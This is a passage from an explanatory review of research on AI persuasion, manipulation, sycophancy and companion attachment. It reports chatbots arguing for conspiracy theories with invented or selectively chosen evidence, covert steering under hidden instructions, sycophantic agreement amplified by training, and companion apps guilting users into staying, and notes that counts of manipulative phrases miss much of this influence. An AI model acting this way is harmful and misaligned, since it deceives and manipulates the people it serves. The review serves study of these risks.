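| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, then, arguments against conspiracy theories were not consistently more persuasive than arguments for them. In the first experiment, people also trusted AI more after it had argued for a conspiracy theory than after it had argued against one, perhaps because it had agreed with something they already half believed. Large changes in belief were more common among people who heard arguments against their theory. Belief fell by at least 40 points in 16% of them, but rose that much in only 7% of those who heard arguments in favour. When participants drafted social media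 posts and said whether they would share them, arguments against the theory also changed the posts much more than arguments for it did.

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against them almost unchanged. The effect fell partly because GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often after laying out the facts and ending up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, so checking each claim separately wouldn't have shown that the argument was misleading.

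GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without the instruction to be accurate. The researchers told it to promote the theories and allowed it to invent evidence, but it complied only 21% of the time, and average belief in them fell by 14 points. The other three new models complied at least 88% of the time, and 41% to 89% of their claims were false. Newer models are therefore not automatically safer in this respect, but a developer can build one that mostly refuses.

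### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All of these trials paid people to discuss a subject that the study was about. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, wanted to know what happens when people talk with a chatbot about whatever they like. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they assigned 3,160 of these people at random to three groups:

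- For 1,422 people, hidden instructions told the chatbot to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It was to do this in a sentence or two, only when the conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once per conversation.
- Another 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

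Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. If the payment had been on a ballot, overt persuasion would have shifted the vote by an estimated 21 percentage points and covert persuasion by an estimated 1 point, though the covert shift could easily be zero.

The overt effect was about 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale, close to what AI achieved in the contest with experts. So these voters weren't unusually hard to persuade, and something about the covert condition must explain the difference.

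### Why the effect was so much smaller

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade participants about basic income. Velez and colleagues chose the topic because it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Even so, only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic after five weeks. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested questions to everyone's home screen, but by the end, 40% of the covert group had still never seen basic income mentioned.

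Being in the covert group raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If the hidden instructions affected nobody else, the average effect on the people they reached was about

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

standard deviations. Missed opportunities therefore explain a factor of two, but the overt conversation was still about five times as effective.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it. The remaining gap is in acceptance, and part of it is probably because the covert chatbot said less about basic income, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 for the overt one. If the number of claims matters, one passing remark shouldn't persuade people much. However, people whose earlier conversations suggested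 plenty of openings for the topic had 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.8 for those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from repetition.

Time also explains some of the gap. The researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, while the covert remarks could be weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the effect on those reached was 0.14. This comparison isn't randomised, and people who had just been talking about money may differ from the rest. Taken at face value, it means delay accounts for another factor of two in the gap, and the overt conversation was only about two and a half times as effective as a recent covert one.

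Other trials confirm that the effects fade. In the Science trials, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people five to ten months after they had talked with an AI or a human about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. Velez and colleagues dropped a survey planned for four weeks after their first because the covert effect was so small, so they don't know how much of the 0.36 would have lasted. If it faded by the same proportion as the AI's effect in Hackenburg's survey, about 0.05 would remain several months later.

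Secrecy doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since hidden instructions can evidently work once people are already talking about the subject. In a side experiment, the researchers paid the same participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to be positive about social media. Compared with a balanced chatbot, this moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

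Much therefore depends on how often people raise politics themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude involved elections or voting and nearly 6% involved politics, public policy or social issues. Even a small share amounts to many conversations on a popular chatbot. People who bring up politics are probably more interested in it than most, and their views tend to be harder to change.

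A company could instruct its chatbot to raise a subject more often or argue harder, but users might notice. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it. But these participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive messages, which ordinary users wouldn't expect. Velez and colleagues also changed only the chatbot's instructions, without the kind of post-training that had made the small Llama model so much more persuasive. A determined company could therefore probably exceed 0.034.

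Real campaigns also have opponents, while the participants in these trials heard from one persuader at a time. The closest these trials came to a competing message was the correction that Costello and colleagues gave to everyone who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory. One participant was 49% confident that the government controls people's behaviour with chemical trails from aircraft. That confidence rose to 99% after a conversation with GPT-4o and fell to 10% after the correction. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19 points on average and left people about 6 points more sceptical than at the start. But the correction came straight after the first conversation, and the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them. A political opponent would have to reach the same person later, without a neutral party to confirm that the other side had lied.

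## Telling manipulation from persuasion, and measuring it

In a persuasion trial, a 10-point change in someone's opinion counts the same whether good evidence or an invented figure caused it. Most people would call only the second case manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes the two, which matters to anyone testing a chatbot for manipulation, because the test has to define what counts as manipulation.

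Three cases help to compare their definitions. In each, a company has built a chatbot to steer people towards a particular choice:

- A patient is considering an operation. The chatbot tells him, truthfully, that 10% of patients die.
- A voter asks about a new local tax. The chatbot gives her forty claims against it in ten minutes, far more than she can check.
- A saver asks where to put her money. The chatbot recommends a fund that really is the best one for her, and adds that someone with her instinct for finance will see why.

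### Three definitions

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts the main definitions into groups. One group defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal message that made people drink Coke without thinking, if such messages worked as well as people imagine. But the patient, the voter and the saver all think about what the chatbot writes, so on a strict reading it doesn't manipulate any of them. A looser reading counts every influence that isn't a reason, including fear and flattery. That would also make it manipulative to show people graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking or to dress up for a job interview.

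Noggle himself treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous without cause. This account covers much more than lying, but it doesn't easily explain why pressure can be manipulative. The automatic reminder that arrives every morning until Marek gives in doesn't give him a false belief, yet people often call nagging manipulative. Noggle has since argued that such pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake.

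Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator deliberately exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making in a way that person doesn't notice and couldn't easily discover. Arguments and threats, by contrast, are made openly. Critics point out that nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues reply that someone whose guilt trip is obvious has attempted manipulation without succeeding. One experiment gives them some support. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people who saw a chatbot's manipulative tactics disclosed during the conversation moved 3.3 points towards its goal, compared with 15.3 points for people who didn't. The disclosures may also have made people distrust the chatbot in general.

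The table shows when each definition would count the three cases as manipulation.

| | "10% of patients die" | Forty claims in ten minutes | A good fund, with flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Only if every appeal to fear counts | Only if the volume persuades her and the content doesn't | Only if every appeal to vanity counts |
| Faulty mental state | If his fear is out of proportion to the danger | If she mistakes a long list for a strong case | If she ends up overrating her own judgement |
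| Hidden influence | If he can't tell that the chatbot chose "10% die" over "90% survive" for its effect | If she can't tell how the chatbot selected the claims | If she doesn't notice the flattery |

The second and third definitions do better than the first because they explain how the same sentence can be fair in one conversation and manipulative in another. If the patient is more likely to die without the operation and the chatbot leaves that out, a true figure misleads him. A judge can't apply either definition from the sentence alone, and has to know how dangerous the alternative is, what the chatbot left out, or what the patient noticed.

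### Can something without intentions manipulate?

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation must be intentional, and Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, attributes the same view to Noggle. If they are right, a chatbot without intentions can't manipulate anyone, although its makers can use it to do so. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) accordingly looks for the designer's intention, for instance in how a company advertises its product. Its example is the companion app Replika, whose publisher tells users they can form "an actual emotional connection" with it. This approach is harder to apply when a system does things its designer never planned.

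The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different notifications and keeps whichever brings the most people back to an app. Suppose it settles on one that makes users feel guilty. The designers only wanted people to return, and the algorithm has no concept of guilt. If manipulation requires intention, nobody has manipulated these users, although a marketing department that chose the same message on purpose would have.

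Other researchers therefore drop the requirement of intent. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) argues that a language agent's behaviour can be manipulative without intent, because the aim is to notice and reduce that behaviour. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* identifies the algorithm as the manipulator. The philosopher Michael Klenk says that manipulators are careless, in that they use whatever method works without regard to whether it shows people good reasons. The reward model in the *Science* trials fits this description well because it picked the reply with the largest predicted effect on belief, so a good reason had an advantage over a bad one only if it was more persuasive.

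*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) takes a middle position, counting a system as having intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This requires no claim about what goes on in a mind. CICERO would probably qualify, since it predicted how other players would respond to a draft message before sending it. A chatbot that repeated a scare story from its training text probably wouldn't. The definition is hard to apply to language models because any planning they do is usually hidden inside the network.

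The definition of manipulation that doesn't require intention is better for protecting users, because a notification that makes them feel guilty affects them the same way whether a person or a system chose it. Intention still matters for deciding whom to blame, though it seems fair to hold designers responsible for manipulation they didn't intend if they took too little care to prevent it.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

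*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm comes from the method, which undermines the person's ability to reason and decide. Outcome harm occurs if the person ends up believing or doing something bad for them. A saver who buys the right fund because of flattery suffers process harm at most, as does a patient whom a chatbot tries and fails to frighten. Honest advice can also turn out badly, without any manipulation.

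Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind hold that manipulation always involves process harm. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) says that deception always involves process harm too, because it always bypasses a person's rational decision-making.

Philosophers are more divided, though few think manipulation is always wrong on balance. If an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, most people would approve, though many would still prefer an honest method if one were available. That preference suggests that manipulation counts against an act even when something else outweighs it. One explanation is that manipulation takes away people's control over their own decisions. Sarah Buss objects that deceived people still make their own choices, and that courtship often involves much manipulation. *Autonomy and online manipulation*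 argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

Claudia Mills offers a different explanation, that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" and will use a bad one as readily as a good one. This fits the saver's case better than the argument from autonomy does. She made her own choice and it was a good one, but the company would have had the chatbot flatter her into a bad fund just as willingly. Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, but he uses the word so broadly that it includes calming someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier.

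Akbulut and colleagues measured both the frequency of manipulative tactics, which they call propensity, and the change in people's beliefs or behaviour, which they call efficacy. They did so because measuring outcomes alone would miss the flattering chatbot, and they couldn't tell how much difference the tactics made just by counting them.

### What 10,101 people did

The DeepMind team ran nine experiments with 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, and used Gemini 3 Pro.

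About a third of the participants formed the control group. Instead of talking with the model, they turned over on-screen cards that favoured one side, such as six arguments for cutting federal funding of public broadcasters. In most persuasion trials, the control group is told nothing about the subject. Because this one also received one-sided persuasion, the study measures how much more effect a conversation has than reading cards.

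Everyone else exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. In the explicit steering condition, the team instructed the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In the non-explicit steering condition, the team gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or make things up. Even non-explicit steering doesn't meet the team's definition of rational persuasion, which requires the goal to be open.

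To measure propensity, the researchers counted eight manipulative cues, which they chose after consulting outside experts:

- appeals to fear that exaggerate a danger or invent one
- appeals to guilt
- othering and maligning, such as unfairly blaming a group of people for a problem
- raising doubts about the people and institutions around the user, such as the news media
- making users doubt their own memory, abilities or point of view
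- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform.

The list omits flattery and giving people more claims than they can check. The patient's statistic would count only if the chatbot exaggerated the danger. A model could therefore behave like the chatbot in all three cases and get a perfect score.

Efficacy was measured using ratings from 0 to 100 that people gave before and after. People counted as having changed sides if their rating crossed the midpoint in the intended direction. Those who already leaned that way counted as having strengthened their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

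The researchers then gave people a chance to act. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a $3, £3 or ₹180 bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could stake a small bonus on their choice. In health, they compared two supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that left some users groggy and a slower one that didn't, and could spend part of their bonus on a trial supply.

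| Share of people who... | Flip cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| strengthened their view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance:** changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| strengthened their view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| staked their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
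| **Health:** changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| strengthened their view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| gave up some bonus | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The differences in money given for policy and health could be due to chance. In finance and health, the researchers also asked whether people wanted to consult an adviser, and the model had no clear effect on their answers.

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which can make a difference look larger than comparing percentages would. In finance, 316 people strengthened their view after explicit steering and 328 didn't, compared with 99 and 489 after the cards. Dividing 316/328 by 99/489 gives an odds ratio of 4.76, but the share of people who strengthened their view was only about three times as high after explicit steering.

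### Differences between subjects and countries

DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), says that the AI was least effective on health and that success in one subject doesn't predict success in another. The ranking depends partly on the cards the model was compared with. When instructed to manipulate, the model strengthened more people's views in health (59%) than in finance (49%). It looks weaker in health because the health cards strengthened the views of 58% of people, while the finance cards did so for only 17%. The health cards showed what looked like reviews from other users, and the finance cards gave analysts' opinions.

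The cards don't fully explain the results, because the model also got fewer people to change sides on health than on finance. Participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health. The team suspects that safety training on medical topics made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions.

India differed from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indians were more likely to commit money in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. In the policy experiments, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views and to donate. But these comparisons pool people who talked with the model and people who read cards, so they don't show whether the model's advantage over the cards differed by country. Some of the tasks also differed between countries. The results are still a good reason to test in more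 than one country.

### More cues without much more effect

A second language model checked all of Gemini's responses in the policy experiments for the eight cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the researchers had asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they had given Gemini only a covert goal. Yet 49% of people changed sides in the first condition and 46% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

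Some cues were even associated with less persuasion. People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned a group or cast doubt on people's sources of information. No cue was clearly linked to what people did. The causation may run the other way, since a model might appeal to fear when someone isn't changing their mind.

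The study shows that the number of cues was a poor guide to success on policy questions, but it doesn't show that manipulative tactics don't work. The researchers counted cues only in the policy experiments. In the health conversations, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%, but the number of cues is unknown. Explicit steering did significantly better than non-explicit steering on three of the 12 measures, all of them about beliefs. The two sets of instructions also differed in more than the cues, because only one of them forbade deception.

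The counts are rough too. The judging model was correct on about 95% of clear examples but matched human labels on only 57% of a difficult set. Experts who reviewed a few of the difficult cases agreed with the model only slightly more than chance (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and with ordinary people no more than chance. The philosophical definitions give reason to expect this, because whether an appeal to fear is excessive depends on the real danger, which the response may not mention.

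Efficacy has a different weakness, because it also counts honest persuasion. People who changed sides because the model made a good argument are counted alongside people it frightened. For ethical reasons, the researchers also couldn't cause any real harm, so they invented the funds, the supplements and the campaign groups. People may be easier to sway on an imaginary fund than on their own savings, because they have no experience of it to compare with what the model tells them. On the other hand, the model had only one short text conversation and made no special effort to exploit personal information.

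### What a count of suspicious phrases misses

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in everyday advice. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK talk with GPT-4o about questions such as whether to start investing. In most conditions the model had a hidden aim, either harmful, such as encouraging risky investments, or in the person's interest. The researchers then analysed the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion.

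Scores for particular tactics, dishonesty or unfairness barely correlated with how far people's beliefs moved (−0.05 to 0.04). A general rating of how persuasive the model was correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.14. Shen and colleagues also had language models predict each person's final rating, and the predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. But the models were also given the person's starting rating. Someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up, so a model could predict fairly well without understanding the conversation.

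Counting phrases is still useful as a partial measure of process harm, because trying to frighten people is bad behavior even if they ignore it. But a low count is poor evidence that a model has little influence. In the policy experiments, leaving out the instruction to manipulate cut the share of responses with a cue by about 70% but made almost no difference to how many people changed sides. Training a model to avoid the eight cues might therefore greatly improve its score without making it less influential.

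Simulated users make phrase counts cheaper, but they can't replace people. When language models played the participants in the DeepMind study, cues appeared in 64.5% of responses with explicit steering and 22.3% with a covert goal alone, both more than twice the rates with real people. When the model was simply helping the simulated user decide, only 1.9% of its responses contained a cue, so the covert goal seems to have brought out manipulative tactics that the instructions didn't ask for.

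A tester could therefore ask the model the same question with and without the hidden goal, then compare what it recommends and what it leaves out, rather than look for suspicious phrases. If the saver's chatbot recommends a different fund once that fund's owner is paying for it, the company is steering her, even if every sentence is polite and accurate.

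## Flattery, attachment and belief change over long use

A chatbot with no hidden goal can still change what people believe by agreeing with them. Suppose Ines snapped at Marek in front of their colleagues. She thinks she was justified, but asks a chatbot whether she was wrong. If it replies that anyone would have lost patience, she may become surer of her view and less willing to apologise. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

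### How training turns a slight preference into a habit

Some of this tendency comes from post-training. Developers show people two replies to the same message, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. The usual formula is

P(first reply wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two replies. Suppose a user's message contains a mistake, and raters prefer a reply that agrees with it to one that corrects it 55% of the time. To match their choices, the reward model has to score the agreeing reply higher by

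ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

The developers then train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from how it wrote before. If this training works perfectly, the new probability of a reply y is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / λ)

where π₀(y) is its old probability and λ is the regularisation strength, which sets how firmly the penalty holds the model back. CICERO's formula for predicting moves has the same form. With λ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that agreed with the mistake half the time had odds of 1 to 1. It now has odds of 7.4 to 1, which means it agrees about 88% of the time.

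| Agreement before training | After, λ = 0.2 | After, λ = 0.1 | After, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 5% | 13% | 28% | 74% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 36% |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the general form of this mechanism in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They point out that a model that gives the right answer a high probability produces few agreeing replies for training to amplify, as the bottom row shows. The sums above assume that all agreeing replies earn the same reward. In practice, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can matter more than the average score.

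The same process reduces sycophancy if raters prefer to see mistakes corrected, so the researchers tested whether real reward models score agreement or correction higher. They wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Correction scored higher on average for most prompts, but agreement scored higher for roughly 30 to 40% of them. When the researchers sampled several replies and kept the one with the highest score, larger samples led to more agreement on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less on the others.

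Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes are a bigger problem when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies, as happens when a company learns from its users' feedback. One remedy is to reduce the reward for agreeing. In the worked example, subtracting 0.20 would keep agreement at 50%. But the developer should do this only when the user is wrong, which requires a reliable way to tell.

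### What agreement does to people's judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave eleven models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

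The team then had 800 people talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel of their own. One version affirmed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other disapproved. On seven-point scales, people who talked with the affirming version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had used the affirming version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had used the disapproving one.

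Some of that difference may come from the criticism rather than the flattery, since no group talked with a neutral chatbot. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared sycophantic and neutral chatbots with 1,099 people in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. After one conversation, the sycophantic version had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, and people often take a neutral reply as approval, which would shrink any difference. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that flattery accounts for the whole effect.

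Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared sycophantic advice with no advice. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares or give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others talked for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or one prompted to be more sycophantic.

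The ordinary chatbot supported the user's leaning with 62% of the considerations it raised. Yet users who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had decided alone. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had expected the chatbot to push users further apart. The more sycophantic version brought users together less, but it didn't push them apart. They also found it less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one.

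The two sets of results are compatible because a flattering adviser can be worse than a frank one and still better than none. Even a one-sided conversation brings up things the person hadn't considered. The decisions also differed. Someone choosing an investment has less pride at stake than someone recalling a quarrel, and may take the opposing 38% of considerations more seriously.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect flattery and discount it. Discounting it can make a large difference to what they believe. Suppose Ines is 60% sure she was right in a quarrel, and believes the chatbot judges such quarrels correctly four times out of five. If it agrees with her, she should become 86% sure. If she asks again in a new conversation, gets the same answer and treats it as an independent opinion, she reaches 96%. But if the chatbot would have agreed with her whatever had happened, its replies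 carry no information, like babbling in a game of cheap talk, and she should still be 60% sure.

Discounting a chatbot's flattery may not fully protect people. The 2026 paper *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* describes a mathematical model in which a perfectly rational user can become convinced of something false. It reports that making the chatbot stick to facts, or warning the user about sycophancy, lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Even a chatbot that sticks to facts can flatter by choosing which ones to mention. The model shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

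*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines real cases. In those logs, the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an idea was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The logs come from conversations that had already gone wrong, so the figure is little evidence of how chatbots behave in ordinary ones.

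People also have to notice flattery before they can discount it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated strongly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than restrained ones. But in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), where novices used chatbots to solve technical problems, most couldn't tell the two kinds apart. Novices probably have the most trouble because they don't know when the chatbot should have objected.

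### What happens over weeks

The covert political chatbot had little effect over eight weeks, but it could influence users only when a relevant subject came up. A chatbot can flatter or befriend its users in any conversation, so prolonged use could matter more.

The best-known trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, 2025), asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It randomly assigned them to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked. On average, people became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Because everyone used a chatbot, either change could be due to the season.

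The differences between the assigned groups were small. For the same amount of daily use, people who spoke ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed, on a four-point scale, and 0.07 to 0.11 points less dependent on the chatbot, on a five-point scale. People given personal subjects were 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent. These comparisons aren't purely random, because the assignment also affected how much people used the chatbot. The expressive voice led to 6.2 minutes of use a day, compared with 4.4 for typing, so people with equal use in different groups were somewhat different kinds of people.

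The trial is better known for another finding, that heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This is a correlation, because the trial didn't assign anyone to heavy use. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, so the finding doesn't simply mean that lonely people use chatbots more. But someone whose partner left in the second week might have become lonelier and, for the same reason, talked to ChatGPT more.

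In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a pattern in a Llama model's internal activity that made it seek a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, claiming feelings and showing personal interest. They added or subtracted this pattern in different amounts to make five versions of the model, from cold to very warm. Each of 2,028 UK adults talked with one randomly assigned version every weekday for four weeks.

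At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People with a warm version were also about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, a difference that grew over the month, and they became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Moderately warm versions produced the strongest attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was only slightly less warm than these.

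The warm versions improved people's mood slightly more after each conversation, but after four weeks they had made no detectable difference to emotional health, loneliness or social connection. People assigned to discuss emotional subjects ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those assigned to discuss politics.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who became sadder at parting while liking the chatbot less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. This pattern is an early signal, not a diagnosis. Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and some sadness at a goodbye is normal.

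Two smaller trials compared chatbots with other activities:

- Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people either talk with the companion app Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Replika had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. People who saw it as more humanlike reported more benefit to their relationships, but that is a correlation, and their scores for social health didn't change more than other people's.
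- UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial at the University of British Columbia with 296 new students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. A supportive chatbot did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal.

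Only 155 people finished the Replika trial, so it could have missed a modest effect. But the null results suggest that a few minutes a day with an AI companion neither cures nor causes loneliness in most people.

Sycophancy may have a subtler effect over several weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group became more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot, and were almost as inclined to turn to it as to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, versus 5.70). They spent just as much time with other people and were no less willing to admit they might be wrong.

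The drop in satisfaction is small and was not one of the trial's main outcomes. The researchers also picked dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, where flattery should do the most damage. Their explanation is still plausible. People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt nearly as well understood by it as by the people they knew, and friends may seem like hard work by comparison.

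When another 500 people tried all three styles, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked extra flattery less, but their ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, so people may want about as much flattery as they now get.

### When attachment is a moral problem

Companion-like systems have benefits. Comfort is worth something even if it fades by the next day, and a chatbot is available at three in the morning to someone who can't face a doctor. It can also help people practise, as Ines could by rehearsing her apology to Marek. The letters in Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that she would be more likely to send it if the chatbot told her she was wrong.

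Averages can hide large benefits and harms to a few people. Kirk and colleagues cite research in which chatbots appeared to ease suicidal thoughts, and lawsuits over the deaths of young users. A trial with 2,000 people would probably miss a harm that affects one in 10,000, though the same harm would affect 10,000 people on a service with a hundred million users.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems* that "pseudo-intimacy" with machines threatens people's emotional autonomy. They rely largely on the link between heavy use and loneliness, which can't show that chatbots cause loneliness. Attachment also isn't wrong in itself. It is hard to say who has been wronged if a widower talks with a companion app every evening, knows it is software, enjoys it and still sees his friends.

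The case changes if the company uses the widower's attachment against him. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit in which five of six companion apps answered users' goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt, which kept people talking longer. If he stays up because the app tells him it will be lonely, the company is exploiting his kindness, even if he is no worse off.

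The user's beliefs also matter. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a warm version made people somewhat more likely to think that AI systems are conscious and have feelings. Someone who turns down an invitation to avoid hurting an app's feelings is making a sacrifice because of a belief the designers may have given him. Even a user who doesn't think the app has feelings depends on a company that can change the companion's personality, raise the price or shut it down. The more attached he is, the harder it is to refuse the company's terms.

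## What happens when agents deal with and influence one another

Language models agree too readily with their users, and many also agree too readily with each other. Developers often have several agents discuss a question, hoping they will catch each other's mistakes. Agents acting for different people have also begun to bargain with one another, and flaws in their behavior can cost someone money.

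### Giving way to a majority

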